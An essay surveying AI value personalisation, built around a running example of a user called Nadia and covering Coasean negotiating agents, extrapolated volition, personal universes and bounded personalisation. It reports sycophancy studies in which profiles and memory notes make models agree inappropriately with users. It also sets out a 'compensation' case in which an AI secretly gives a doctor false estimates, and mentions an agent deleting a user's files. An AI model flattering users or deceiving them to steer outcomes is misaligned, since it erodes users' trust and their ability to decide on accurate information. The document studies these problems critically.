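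The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining usually isn't, because people have to find one another, negotiate and enforce the result. Economists call these efforts transaction costs, and Krier expects AI agents to remove most of them. In one example, you have a child with asthma, and your agent quotes a price for delivery trucks to use your street. A truck's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour, then either pays you and your neighbours or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price and clear the road.

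Obadia (2026) sets out a British research programme on agents that act as people's "faithful representatives". *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of such agents, predicts that people will weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, so they may knowingly accept an agent that represents them imperfectly.

An agent needs more exact information about Nadia to bargain for her than to advise her. Suppose the restaurant below her flat wants to keep its terrace open until midnight on Fridays and offers the residents money. Her +1.00 for personal security doesn't indicate whether she would accept $10 or $50 a Friday. If she would need $40 to put up with the noise but her agent estimates $15, it will accept an offer of $20. Over a year of 52 Fridays, she is $1,040 worse off by her own standards. Her agent would still compare $20 with $15 and report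 a gain of $260, so its records would not reveal the mistake.

Even an accurate price can misrepresent a person's values. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might cheaply sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash. Nadia might accept $15 because her rent has gone up, which is also why she took the Sunday shifts. Krier would therefore give everyone an equal vote on some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, instead of relying on prices.

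Her agent might also have reason to misreport what she wants. Krier suggests that residents form a bargaining club. Each member's agent privately enters the lowest payment the member would accept, and software turns the figures into a single offer. Members can sometimes gain by exaggerating, although Krier says they do best by being honest, because everyone gets the same payment and an inflated figure only risks losing the deal. Suppose three households need $20, $30 and $50, and the club asks for enough per household to satisfy all of them, which is $50 each, or $150 in total. If the third household claims to need $70, the club will ask for $210. A restaurant willing to pay $240 would still agree, and every household would get an extra $20.

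Krier's second safeguard against people naming absurd prices is to charge them a fee that rises with the price they claim. This would discourage exaggeration, but it would also charge people who truly hate noise for saying so.

Krier limits this bargaining first by law, so no agent may help with a crime, and then by the rules of the company that provides the agent. Within those limits, users should be free to adapt the agent to their own values and should control the "cognitive profile" it builds of them. Krier calls this the hardest part of the proposal and leaves open how to show that an agent is aligned with its user.

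Daniel Sosebee's *Personal-Values Alignment Tech* (2026) responds to this gap. Sosebee prefers to call the stored description a "values profile", since its purpose is to let a software advocate speak for the user's values. The advocate could read the profile as text or train on data about the user, the methods Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared. Sosebee adds a separate maintenance system that would keep the advocate up to date as the user's values change. He offers this as a framework for discussion, not a design, so Krier's question is still open.

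Krier relies heavily on competition to get rid of bad agents, and expects the cost of switching to fall almost to zero. But Nadia would first have to notice that her deals were poor, and her records show a gain of $260. A new agent would also have to learn about her from the beginning unless she could bring her profile with her. Krier sees another safeguard in having millions of pairs of users and agents, a huge experiment in which no single failure would be a catastrophe. But Krier also expects many of those agents to be derived from a few common models. If one of those models gave tradition too little weight, as the model in the study by Yun and colleagues did, millions of agents could make the same kind of bad deal.

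### The values a person would hold after reflection

People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Krier isn't sure whether an agent should correct for this or represent its owner as she is. An agent that corrects for it starts to serve values its owner doesn't quite have yet.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known account of where this could lead. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. A helper who knew it was in box B would give him that one instead. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what a person would want if they knew more, had more time and ability to think, and were more like the person they wish they were. He wanted an AI to work this out for all of humanity and act where people's volitions agreed.

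Extrapolating one person's volition leaves out the comparison with other people. For Nadia, a system might start with a fact, such as the cheaper flat's owner planning to sell the building. It might then infer that, with more time to think, she would realise she has been using the rent as an excuse to avoid her father. It might also consider that she would like to be less anxious about money. Each addition could change what the system does for her and moves the system further from anything she would say today.

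Yudkowsky describes several ways this can fail to give a usable answer. *Muddle* means the person's wishes still contradict each other, as when a wiser Nadia is as torn between security and independence as the present one. *Spread* means the result is unpredictable. Nadia might become religious if she read one book first and an entrepreneur if she began with another. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Nadia. She would accept the point about the flat at once, while the point about her father might take a long and painful conversation. A superintelligence might reach conclusions that no explanation could convey to her.

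A fully informed self may also be impossible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that nobody could have full first-hand knowledge of every life open to them. For example, to know what it is like to live in one village and never hear of any other life, you would have to be ignorant of the lives you were meant to compare it with. If Sobel is right, there is no single best-informed Nadia for the system to consult, and its designers would have to choose between several partly informed versions of her.

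In *Ambitious vs. Narrow Value Learning* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a spectrum between two kinds of value learning. In *ambitious value learning*, the system learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if she died tomorrow. It might spend the coming months on goals quite different from hers if it judged that they would serve her better in the end. In *narrow value learning*, the system learns the goals she is pursuing at present, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. "Narrow" describes what the system learns, so a general assistant can be a narrow value learner.

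Ambitious learning is harder because it needs answers to questions that people are unsure about and answer inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. It also has to apply those answers in circumstances nobody has experienced. Narrow learning avoids most of these problems. Christiano points out that people's ordinary goals include understanding their situation and staying in control of it, so a narrow learner could help them keep control of the AI.

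However, narrow learning can make a system too quick to serve a person's immediate goals. On a Sunday, Nadia's immediate goal is to cover her shift, and a system that learned only this would help her find more shifts. An ambitious learner might decline them on her behalf and book a train to her father's. It would be better for the assistant to ask her whether she still wants to work every Sunday, an approach well between narrow and ambitious learning.

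### A universe for each person

A superintelligence that had worked out everyone's idealised values would still face conflicts between them. In *Personal Universes* (2019), later published in a journal as *Metaverse*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy divides value alignment into extracting values from individuals, merging them into something everyone can accept, and encoding the result in a machine. He considers merging the hardest step, and probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes leaving people's values unmerged.

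A superintelligence would give each person a simulated universe that they couldn't distinguish from reality, and would keep adjusting it to fit their extrapolated volition. Someone who wanted to be a king or a criminal could be one among simulated people, without harming anybody real. Users could undo actions they regretted. If the AI running one universe failed, the damage would stay inside that universe.

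Yampolskiy assumes that some present or future method will extract people's values accurately, and also sets aside the problem of encoding them. That is a fair way to isolate one problem, but for personalisation, extraction is the main problem. It also recurs in his proposal. Until the technology matures, he suggests, users might have to state their wishes in precise language. He quotes a model wish for immortality of about 200 words, which limits illness to fifteen days in any year and defines "year" by an ISO standard, and he still expects it to go wrong. He also wants a measure of how well a universe serves its user, though this would add little if extraction were solved, and he admits that such measures are hard to design and easy to abuse.

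**Values about the real world.** A private universe could serve pleasure, excitement and independence very well. But at least nine of the 19 Schwartz values, including caring, dependability, universal concern and the preservation of nature, are about other people or the state of the world. Nadia wants her father to have company. A simulated father could give her the experience of visiting him while her real father sat alone. Yampolskiy suggests that users might be made to forget that they are in a simulation. Nadia would then believe that her father had company when he didn't.

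The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related point in 1974 with a thought experiment about an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked. Nozick thought many of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them. The proposal for personal universes is supposed to serve whatever values people turn out to have, so it can't depend on everyone caring only about their experiences, even if an idealised Nadia might come to do so.

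Yampolskiy calls the arrangement "strictly superior" for everyone except those who value making other people's alignment worse. Nadia is a counterexample, since she wishes nobody harm but would still lose what she cares about most.

Yampolskiy would let her and her father share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, and would give them a "divorce" option. He concedes that the universe would fit each of them less well. Sharing it would again require merging people's values, this time within a family, and the group would probably grow. Her father would want his sister to join, and she would want her own children and friends there. The shared universe would soon contain many people whose values conflict.

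Yampolskiy describes the other people in a simulated universe as philosophical zombies, beings that act exactly like people but have no experiences. Nobody knows whether something could behave like Nadia's father for decades and feel nothing, and there is no accepted test for this. If the inhabitants do have experiences, a user who plays the tyrant would really hurt them. They would also have values, which the system would have to extract and merge with the user's. Designers could make the inhabitants cruder to reduce the chance that they have experiences, but the user might then notice that they were fake.

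The universes need computers and energy in the real world, which a superintelligence would have to share out. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of these universes. This would make conflict rarer, but people could still want more than their share. Yampolskiy suggests that copies of a person from different points in their life could each have a universe. If every copy gets an equal share, people can increase their total by copying themselves. If the copies divide one share, each gets less than someone who was never copied. Either rule favours somebody, so the system must settle a question of fairness on which its users disagree.

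A failure in this shared system would affect everyone, so the claim that damage stays inside one universe applies only to failures of the AIs that run individual universes. Yampolskiy lists the shared system as a weakness of the proposal, along with the risk that people might attack other users' universes.

The proposal reduces the need for merging. Two strangers would no longer have to agree on how to spend a day or what a city should look like. They would still have to agree about real relationships, minds that may be conscious and the division of resources, and people already disagree about these more deeply than about cities.

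### The argument from extrapolation and reach

All of these systems would have to apply Nadia's values in situations that no assessment covered. None of the PVQ's portraits is about a terrace or a lease, so her assistant has to extrapolate, inferring what she would want in one situation from what it knows about her in others. It also acts on her money, her home and her relationships. The same error in her profile should therefore do her more harm, and on this argument, strong personalisation differs from weak in kind.

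Suppose Nadia's real score for personal security is 0 rather than +1.00. In her feed, the error produces too many posts about safety, and she moves a slider to correct it. Her assistant might keep her savings in cash, reject the cheaper flat without mentioning it, discourage her from starting a business and draft a cautious reply to her brother. A sensible person could defend each choice. Nadia might never connect them, although together they would make her life more timid than she wants.

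Errors with a common cause also add up faster than unrelated ones. Suppose the assistant makes 100 decisions, each off by $10. If the errors are unrelated and equally likely to favour her or go against her, most of them cancel out, and the total is typically around $100 either way ($10 times the square root of 100). If they all come from the same wrong score and all go against her, the total is $1,000. A feed also repeats its errors, but only in one part of her life, so her other decisions can make up for them.

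Giving an agent wide access is dangerous even when no values are involved. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. She could at least see that the files were gone, whereas it is harder for a user to notice that an assistant never mentioned a particular flat.

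Narrow systems can also extrapolate and have reach, however. A program that predicts a patient's wishes from old emails extrapolates a long way, and a trading program can bankrupt its owner even if it models nothing else about her. A general assistant that can only talk has less direct reach than either program. On these measures, strong and weak personalisation differ in degree, and some narrow systems are more dangerous than some general ones.

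Narrow and general systems differ more sharply in what their makers can test before release. The designers of a narrow system can check how its outputs depend on a profile, but nobody can list all the situations in which people will use a general assistant. Even a very large test covers only a sample of them, and the most important decision of Nadia's life may not resemble anything in it. Weak personalisation can therefore rely mainly on checks before release, whereas strong personalisation also needs checks while the system is in use. If that counts as a difference in kind, the argument succeeds, though it doesn't show that strong personalisation always does more harm.

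### Asking, explaining and deferring

A general system can provide some of those checks itself, so its generality may help solve much of the problem it creates. Nadia's feed ranker can't ask whether she is tired of crime stories, and a car has no time to discuss how to respond to a pedestrian. But her assistant can ask what she thinks about the lease, explain why it hesitated over the loan and leave both decisions to her.

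Current products work partly in this way. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set for their dots and a separate check before a dot acts. Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, that checks whether Muse's actions meet privacy requirements and asks the user for permission when needed. A privacy check would stop Muse from sending Nadia's bank details to a stranger, but not from sending her brother a polite, secure email refusing him a loan she wanted to give him.

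Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that once a user approves a saved login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. This approval covers access, but the user needs other safeguards for what the dot does with it.

The main weakness of asking is that the assistant has to know when to ask. A sensible rule would be to ask whenever the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of interrupting Nadia. Suppose a wrong decision about the lease would cost her $400 and an interruption costs her $2 worth of attention. If the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance it has misjudged her, the expected cost of a mistake is $40, so it should ask. But if it is overconfident and thinks the chance is 0.1%, it calculates an expected cost of 40 cents and goes ahead without asking. A wrong belief about Nadia can therefore lead the assistant both to make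 a bad decision and to skip the question that would have revealed the error.

Designers can require approval for decisions that are easy to recognise, such as any payment over $200, any contract and any message to a close relative, however confident the assistant is. They can't do the same for omissions. If an assistant searches a thousand flats and shows its user five, she will never review its decisions to leave out the other 995. The assistant could include one flat that it would normally have left out because of her profile, and explain why. Her reaction would be some evidence about whether the profile was right.

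Explanations help only if Nadia examines them critically. A fluent explanation could make her doubt a correct answer, as happened to one participant in Yun and colleagues' study.

An assistant that works through Nadia's accounts can answer much of the argument by asking her and deferring to her. Most of its serious actions are recognisable, she can review them at her own pace, and she can reverse some of them. Asking and deferring help less with a negotiating agent. Krier's agents save effort by settling thousands of small matters instantly, and asking her about each one would bring that effort back. She could set limits beforehand, such as letting her agent agree to anything that lasts a week and costs her under $20. The agent would then have to ask her about the restaurant's offer for a year of Fridays.

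Deferring to a person conflicts with the purpose of a superintelligence that serves her idealised values. If it acts only on what she approves today, it serves her present values with better information, which is close to what Christiano calls narrow value learning. If it acts on conclusions too far from her present views for her to understand, her approval is no longer a check on whether they are right. It could explain them in simpler terms, but she would have to trust it to simplify them honestly, and she couldn't test its honesty by asking it.

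## How far personalisation is desirable

Engineers could measure Nadia's values perfectly and build them into her assistant without a mistake, and people could still disagree about whether the assistant ought to follow them. The usual argument that it should has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values differ, and many of the differences are reasonable.
2. A single standard pooled from many people's judgements overrides those in the minority.
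3. A system that serves someone should serve that person's values.
4. AI systems should therefore be personalised.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes a detailed case along these lines but stops well short of personalising everything. Each premise holds up to a point, and the exceptions suggest limits on the conclusion.

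### What a pooled standard gets wrong

Gârbacea imagines that 60% of the people who judge a model's answers like them direct, while 40% want careful caveats. A developer who trains the model on the pooled judgements will get a model that gives everybody direct answers. When opinion is split on several matters, most people can be in the minority on at least one. Suppose opinion splits 60 to 40 on directness, formality and length, and people's preferences on the three are unrelated. Only about 22% of users (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would side with the majority every time. With ten such matters, the share would be about 0.6%.

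The pool of people giving feedback is also small and unrepresentative. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, write that developers typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed the developers' own guidelines. One early system described a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like.

Gârbacea supports her case with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose Nadia, her brother and her father rank three styles of reply. Nadia's order is gentle, balanced, blunt. Her brother's is balanced, blunt, gentle, and her father's is blunt, gentle, balanced. Two of the three prefer gentle to balanced, two prefer balanced to blunt, and two prefer blunt to gentle, so majority voting produces a cycle. Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can always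 avoid such cycles and also meet three modest conditions: no single person dictates the result, an option that everybody prefers wins, and the group's ranking of two options does not depend on what people think of a third.

She admits that the theorem applies to language models only by analogy. Arrow's proof is about rankings, whereas developers train models on numerical scores, which they can average without producing circular preferences. But if two people score a gentle reply 5 and a blunt one 4, while a third scores them 1 and 6, the blunt reply wins on average (4.67 to 3.67) and loses a vote by two to one. Her main point is that no method of pooling is neutral, because someone has to decide whether strong feelings should count for more.

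Personalisation avoids the need to decide how to weigh different people's values only when one person is affected. If Nadia's assistant negotiates with her brother's assistant about a loan, someone still has to decide how much weight to give her values and his.

Kirk and colleagues add benefits that don't depend on any theorem. They think personalisation could increase autonomy, because people who can change how a model behaves may come to see it as their own tool. They concede that this is an odd thing to expect, given the reputation of targeted advertising. They also expect personalisation to widen access, because a model that adapts could serve people who speak a dialect, mix languages or have a disability that affects how they communicate. However, the people whom the default model serves worst may have to do the most work to adapt it. A dialect speaker might have to correct it daily,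 and a better default would help her more than being able to change the settings.

A single standard needn't give everyone the same reply, either. A model could follow one rule for all users, such as explaining things at the level of the person asking, and still answer a doctor and a patient quite differently. Most of Gârbacea's examples likewise concern how much detail, formality or technical language people want, which a system can adjust without assessing anyone's values.

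For some values, the average is a better guess about a person than their own score. The PVQ's reliability for humility is 0.47, which means that 47% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and 53% is error. Treating everyone as average would miss the 47%, while taking each person's score at face value would include the 53%, so the average is slightly more accurate. For personal security, where reliability is 0.58, the individual score is more accurate, with an error of 42% compared with 58% for the average. A suitable blend of the individual's score and the average is more accurate than either, with an error of about 25% for humility and 24% for security. Even a designer who cares only about fitting Nadia should therefore give some weight to the average.

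### Values and facts that should not bend to the user

Gârbacea asks systems to accommodate "legitimate" variation, which excludes a lot. Suppose Nadia's colleague ranks dominance, or control over people, above everything else. A junior has complained about the rota, and the colleague asks his assistant what to do. It could serve his value by helping him give the junior all the worst shifts, or by helping him apply to become team leader. Both would fit his profile, but the first would harm the junior.

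Other values are harmful in any form. For example, Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, think even a personalised system should not advance a belief in racial superiority.

The premise about service also needs a limit. We expect an accountant to follow a client's appetite for risk, but not to falsify the accounts. Human agents serve their clients' values within rules that protect other people, and we don't consider them disloyal for it. If AI systems are to serve people in the same sense, the argument supports personalisation within similar rules.

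Gârbacea limits personalisation according to whether the system's behaviour mainly affects the user or affects others. Style, tone, length and level of detail may vary freely. Responses on value-laden or emotionally charged subjects may vary with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms other people must be the same for everyone.

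Keeping the facts the same for everyone is harder than this suggests. If Nadia and her colleague both ask about the same loan, the assistant should give them the same interest rate. But it might start by telling Nadia, who cares about security, that the lender can raise the rate, and start by telling her colleague how quickly he would get the money. If it never tells him that the rate can rise, it misleads him even though everything it says is true. The facts given to every user must therefore include whatever anyone would need to know before signing. Models already break this rule by accident. For example, one reply in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments made it sound as if the neighbours' care had been arranged.

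### Stored information and sycophancy

Nadia might also want an adviser who doesn't share her outlook. If she always puts security first, a friend who asks what she gives up for it could be more useful than one who agrees. Gârbacea replies that people have preferences about their own preferences. Many would rather not be surrounded by opinions like their own, and a system could learn this too. The practical obstacle is *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A system could use information about Nadia to work out what she would like to hear.

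People seem to reward agreement. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment, registered in August 2025, in which a thousand British adults spent three to five minutes discussing a subject such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with a chatbot built on GPT-5. The researchers told the bot, at random, to argue for or against and to be outgoing or reserved. Participants who shared its opinion rated it as more competent, warm, trustworthy and persuasive, but the effects were modest. Participants' opinions explained roughly 6% to 8% of the differences in trust, with a correlation of 0.29 in size when the bot argued in favour and 0.24 when it argued against. Matching the bot's personality to the participant's brought no such benefit, and introverts trusted the reserved bot less than extroverts did.

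Although participants rated a like-minded bot as more persuasive, they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed with them. Part of this may be regression to the mean. People who give an unusually extreme answer before a conversation tend to give a milder one afterwards, whatever was said, and that looks like movement towards the opposing bot's view. Even so, a company that tuned its assistant to maximise these ratings would push it towards sharing its users' opinions, and the ratings wouldn't show whether it had helped them think.

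Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how information about real people affects a model's replies. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with and without a student's stored information. Another model judged whether each reply suggested that the person who wrote the post had done anything wrong.

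A memory profile distilled from the student's chats raised agreement with the writer by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after synthetic conversations not drawn from any real user, so any earlier conversation can produce some of the effect.

It isn't always wrong for a model to agree with people, because they may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They created 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular fictional person, and labelled in advance how well founded the claim in each message was. They then tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person.

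| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| A long conversation with a fictional person, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |

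A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the match between profile and person seems to matter more than the extra text. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Kim and colleagues found that an instruction to express a value also loses its effect over a long conversation, so reminding the assistant of Nadia's profile at intervals might restore the side effect along with the benefit.

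The same researchers found one way that training can cause the problem. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on the 20 sets of criteria agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, against 36.93% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, but the result is relevant to personal reward functions. If Nadia's profile ranked "not upsetting people" near the top, a developer who turned the profile into a reward score could train her assistant not to correct her.

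Memory systems, which condense past conversations into short notes for a model to read later, can have a much larger effect. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, then asked a model a multiple-choice question on the subject. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the conversation.

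When GPT-5.2 could read the whole conversation, it switched on 1.1% of the science and medicine questions and 5.7% of the moral ones. When it read notes from one of three commercial memory systems, those rates rose to 2.6–3.7% and 18.1–41.2%, respectively. The notes tended to include the user's belief but omit the assistant's objection to it. One system, Mem0, passed on only 1.3 notes per moral conversation on average. In a variation of the test, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction, so the notes could record a change of mind when the user stated it.

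The moral questions also show that unlimited personalisation and sycophancy can be the same behaviour, which counts as a success or a failure depending on what the system is for. Each question had two answers. The people who originally reviewed the scenarios strongly agreed about which was right, but the simulated user held a principle that favoured the other. Bensal and colleagues count a switch to the user's answer as a failure. A developer who wanted the system to apply its user's values, whatever they were, would count it as a success and consider the 41.2% rate too low.

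Deleting opinions from the memory would only partly help. *PersistBench* (2026) identifies two other kinds of entry that can distort a model's answers: facts about a person's identity, which the model may flatter, and claims of expertise, to which it may defer. A note that Nadia once worked in a bank could make her assistant too ready to accept what she says about interest rates.

The researchers designed most of these tests to provoke agreement, often with fictional users, so the numbers don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. None of the experiments used scores from a value questionnaire, which give a model fewer opinions to echo than a record of someone's chats. But better models alone may not solve the problem, because how the notes are written seems to matter at least as much as which model uses them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched answers on 1.6% of the moral questions when given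 the full conversation and on 40.2% when given notes from Mem0.

### An assistant that works around its user

A system can deceive the person it adapts to without flattering anyone. Swaminathan and Danks show how this could happen when someone other than the user defines success. They imagine a doctor who works with a diagnostic AI. The two are supposed to diagnose patients accurately, but the doctor also enjoys interesting operations, so she tends to judge patients sicker than they are.

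Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of needing surgery, and the doctor always adds 15 points to whatever the AI reports. She records 55% if it reports 40%, and the correct 40% if it reports 25%. Training that rewards the AI for the accuracy of the final record will teach it to report 25%, so it adapts very well to the doctor by giving her false numbers. If the truth is *t* and the doctor adds *b*, the report that makes her record accurate is *t* − *b*, which is honest only when *b* is zero.

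Swaminathan and Danks call this *compensation*, after the psychologists' term for doing extra work because a teammate won't do their share. Compensation could also escalate. If the doctor finds that she operates less than she'd like and starts adding 25 points, the AI will learn to report 15%. If she discovers what it has been doing, she may stop believing anything it tells her.

They consider compensation inevitable in adaptive systems whenever the user's goals differ from the official one. Some would remain even if a developer rewarded the AI for serving the doctor's own goals, they argue, because estimates of a person's goals are always partial and noisy. However, their conclusion depends heavily on how the system learns. The AI in the example gets feedback on what it and this particular doctor achieve together, whereas an assistant that only reads Nadia's profile as text does not. A hospital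 could also reward the AI for the accuracy of its own report rather than the final record. The AI would then report honestly, but the doctor would still operate too often.

Compensation isn't always sinister. Suppose the company behind Nadia's assistant rewards it when users pay their bills on time, and she habitually pays two days late. The assistant might learn to tell her that each bill is due two days before it really is. Many people set their own watches fast for the same reason, but they know they've done it, whereas Nadia wouldn't know that the dates were wrong.

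Swaminathan and Danks think a designer may allow compensation, even secretly, if five conditions hold:

- There is good evidence that the user's values harm someone.
- The people harmed would reasonably consent to the compensation if they knew of it beforehand.
- The official goal matters much more morally than the user's, and is achievable.
- The system compensates no more than it must.
- It actively limits the side effects.

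Patients might well consent to the AI lowering its estimate to spare them needless surgery. But the lowered number corrects for only one doctor's bias. If another doctor covers the shift and takes the 25% at face value, a patient who needs an operation may not get one. The AI could instead report 40% and add that the first doctor's recent estimates have been 15 points too high. Swaminathan and Danks agree that nobody should deceive when another method would work, though they warn that other attempts to reduce bias have often failed. The hospital should at least try the honest approach first.

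### Four positions

Suppose Nadia asks again whether to leave her secure job and start a business. People who disagree about personalisation would want her assistant to do different things.

| Position | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Full personalisation | Judge everything by her values, including which facts to mention and how much other people count |
| Bounded personalisation | Give her the same odds of failure as anyone else, then weigh them by her values |
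| One standard for all | Give her the same information and advice as anyone in her circumstances |
| Helping her examine her values | Ask questions that test whether security is what she wants, and leave the answer to her |

Few people defend **full personalisation**, because other people are nearly always involved. Yampolskiy's proposal for private universes comes closest, but it relies on simulated people to make full personalisation harmless, and even in such a universe Nadia would lose the truth about her father.

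**One standard for all** has the advantage that people can check it together. If every user gets the same model, a tester who finds a fault has found it for everybody. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, makes a similar point about warning labels on sugary drinks: if one person sees the warning and the next doesn't, they have no common experience to argue about, and the warning's designer is harder to hold to account. But a common standard also pushes people in a direction. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. That could make a whole population blander without anybody choosing it.

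Gârbacea and Kirk et al. favour **bounded personalisation**, which works only if the limits can't be traded off against other goals. Suppose a system scores replies from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for fit with the user's values, and gives fit 70% of the weight. A comforting falsehood that scores 1.0 for fit and 0.2 for accuracy totals 0.76. A true answer that scores 0.5 for fit and 1.0 for accuracy totals 0.65, so the system sends the falsehood. Rejecting any reply that scores below 0.9 for accuracy before comparing totals would prevent this. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue for treating truth, privacy and safety this way in the contexts where they apply, so that no amount of user satisfaction can make up for violating them.

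Kirk and colleagues propose limiting personalisation in three tiers, none of which may override the one above it. Laws forbid some things outright, such as inciting genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one might permit a far-right or far-left assistant while another allows only centrist ones. Users then choose within the company's limits.

Developers' published documents already follow this pattern. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each rule in it has a level of authority, and that higher levels take precedence when instructions conflict. OpenAI describes most of the contents as guidelines that "can be overridden by users and developers". According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version placed "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" at user level, so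 a user's explicit instruction could override them.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on a fixed character. *Claude's new constitution* calls the constitution "the final authority on how we want Claude to be and to behave". Any other instruction should be consistent with it, and that would include a user's value profile.

Letting users switch off honesty is more permissive than Gârbacea's limits, which keep accuracy the same for everybody. There are innocent reasons to allow it, such as a game in which the model plays a liar. But Nadia should have to ask for it. Her assistant shouldn't stop contradicting her just because it infers that she dislikes contradiction.

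Kirk and colleagues' middle tier leaves a lot to companies, which have commercial reasons to please their users. Gârbacea wants people to be able to deliberate openly about the limits and contest them, as they can with laws in countries whose citizens disagree about values. That would make the limits more legitimate but require pooling people's judgements, with all the difficulties she describes. Bounded personalisation still needs a pooled standard, though a smaller one.

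### Helping people examine their values

Koralus would change the purpose of the system. Nudges change how a choice is presented without changing the options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Defenders of nudging have suggested that AI could personalise nudges. Koralus fears that a system doing this across a person's whole life would become an "autocomplete for life", and that people's priorities would come less and less from themselves.

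Koralus models his alternative on the philosophy tutor. A good tutor makes sure that the student has faced the main questions about a subject and holds a view that survives them. The tutor doesn't try to convert the student, who may not even be able to tell what the tutor thinks. Koralus says a view is in *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning, if it would survive the appropriate questions. If a machine's question leads Nadia to change her mind by her own judgement, the new view is still hers.

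Some prompts that look harmless also fail the test. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry. He would normally choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, even after an hour's thought. A banner about the most popular dish of the day makes him worry about missing out, so he orders that instead. The banner removed none of his options, but the new choice wouldn't survive reflection.

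Koralus recognises that constant questioning would be exhausting. People also need surroundings in which they'd stand by their quick choices, such as a fridge they have stocked with care. Nadia could discuss once with her assistant how she feels about lending to family, and it could then apply the result to small requests without raising the subject again. Koralus's approach therefore leaves room for a system that applies her values, provided she has examined them. He also wants the questions to be highly personalised, and wants users to control the system and choose the communities whose questions it draws on.

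Philosophers have debated similar proposals under the name of artificial moral advisers. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) compares personalised advisers with generic ones, which apply one creed to everyone, as the Catholic chatbot Father Justin does. Lang prefers personalised advisers for three reasons. First, people have little reason to choose a generic adviser unless they already partly believe its creed. Second, moral choices, such as how to care for a dying parent, depend on the life of the person choosing. Third, a generic adviser can't adapt as its user's values develop.

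Lang doubts that a purely Socratic adviser could be neutral, because something has to determine which questions it asks. If Nadia's assistant asks what would happen if the business failed, she will think about security, whereas asking what she would regret at 70 may lead her to think about independence. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views guide the choice of questions, and relies on the student's freedom to answer differently. That freedom protects a confident student with an hour to spare, but gives much less protection to a tired user who gets one question before bed.

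A personalised adviser also has to decide what to do when its user says they no longer hold a value. Lang imagines a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her a meat dish. Her adviser reminds her that she wants to give up meat, and she replies that she no longer cares. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse. In an example Lang takes from Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, someone asks an adviser to apply utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. The advice is so demanding that the person gives up utilitarianism. They may have honestly learned something or may be making an excuse, and the two may sound the same in conversation.

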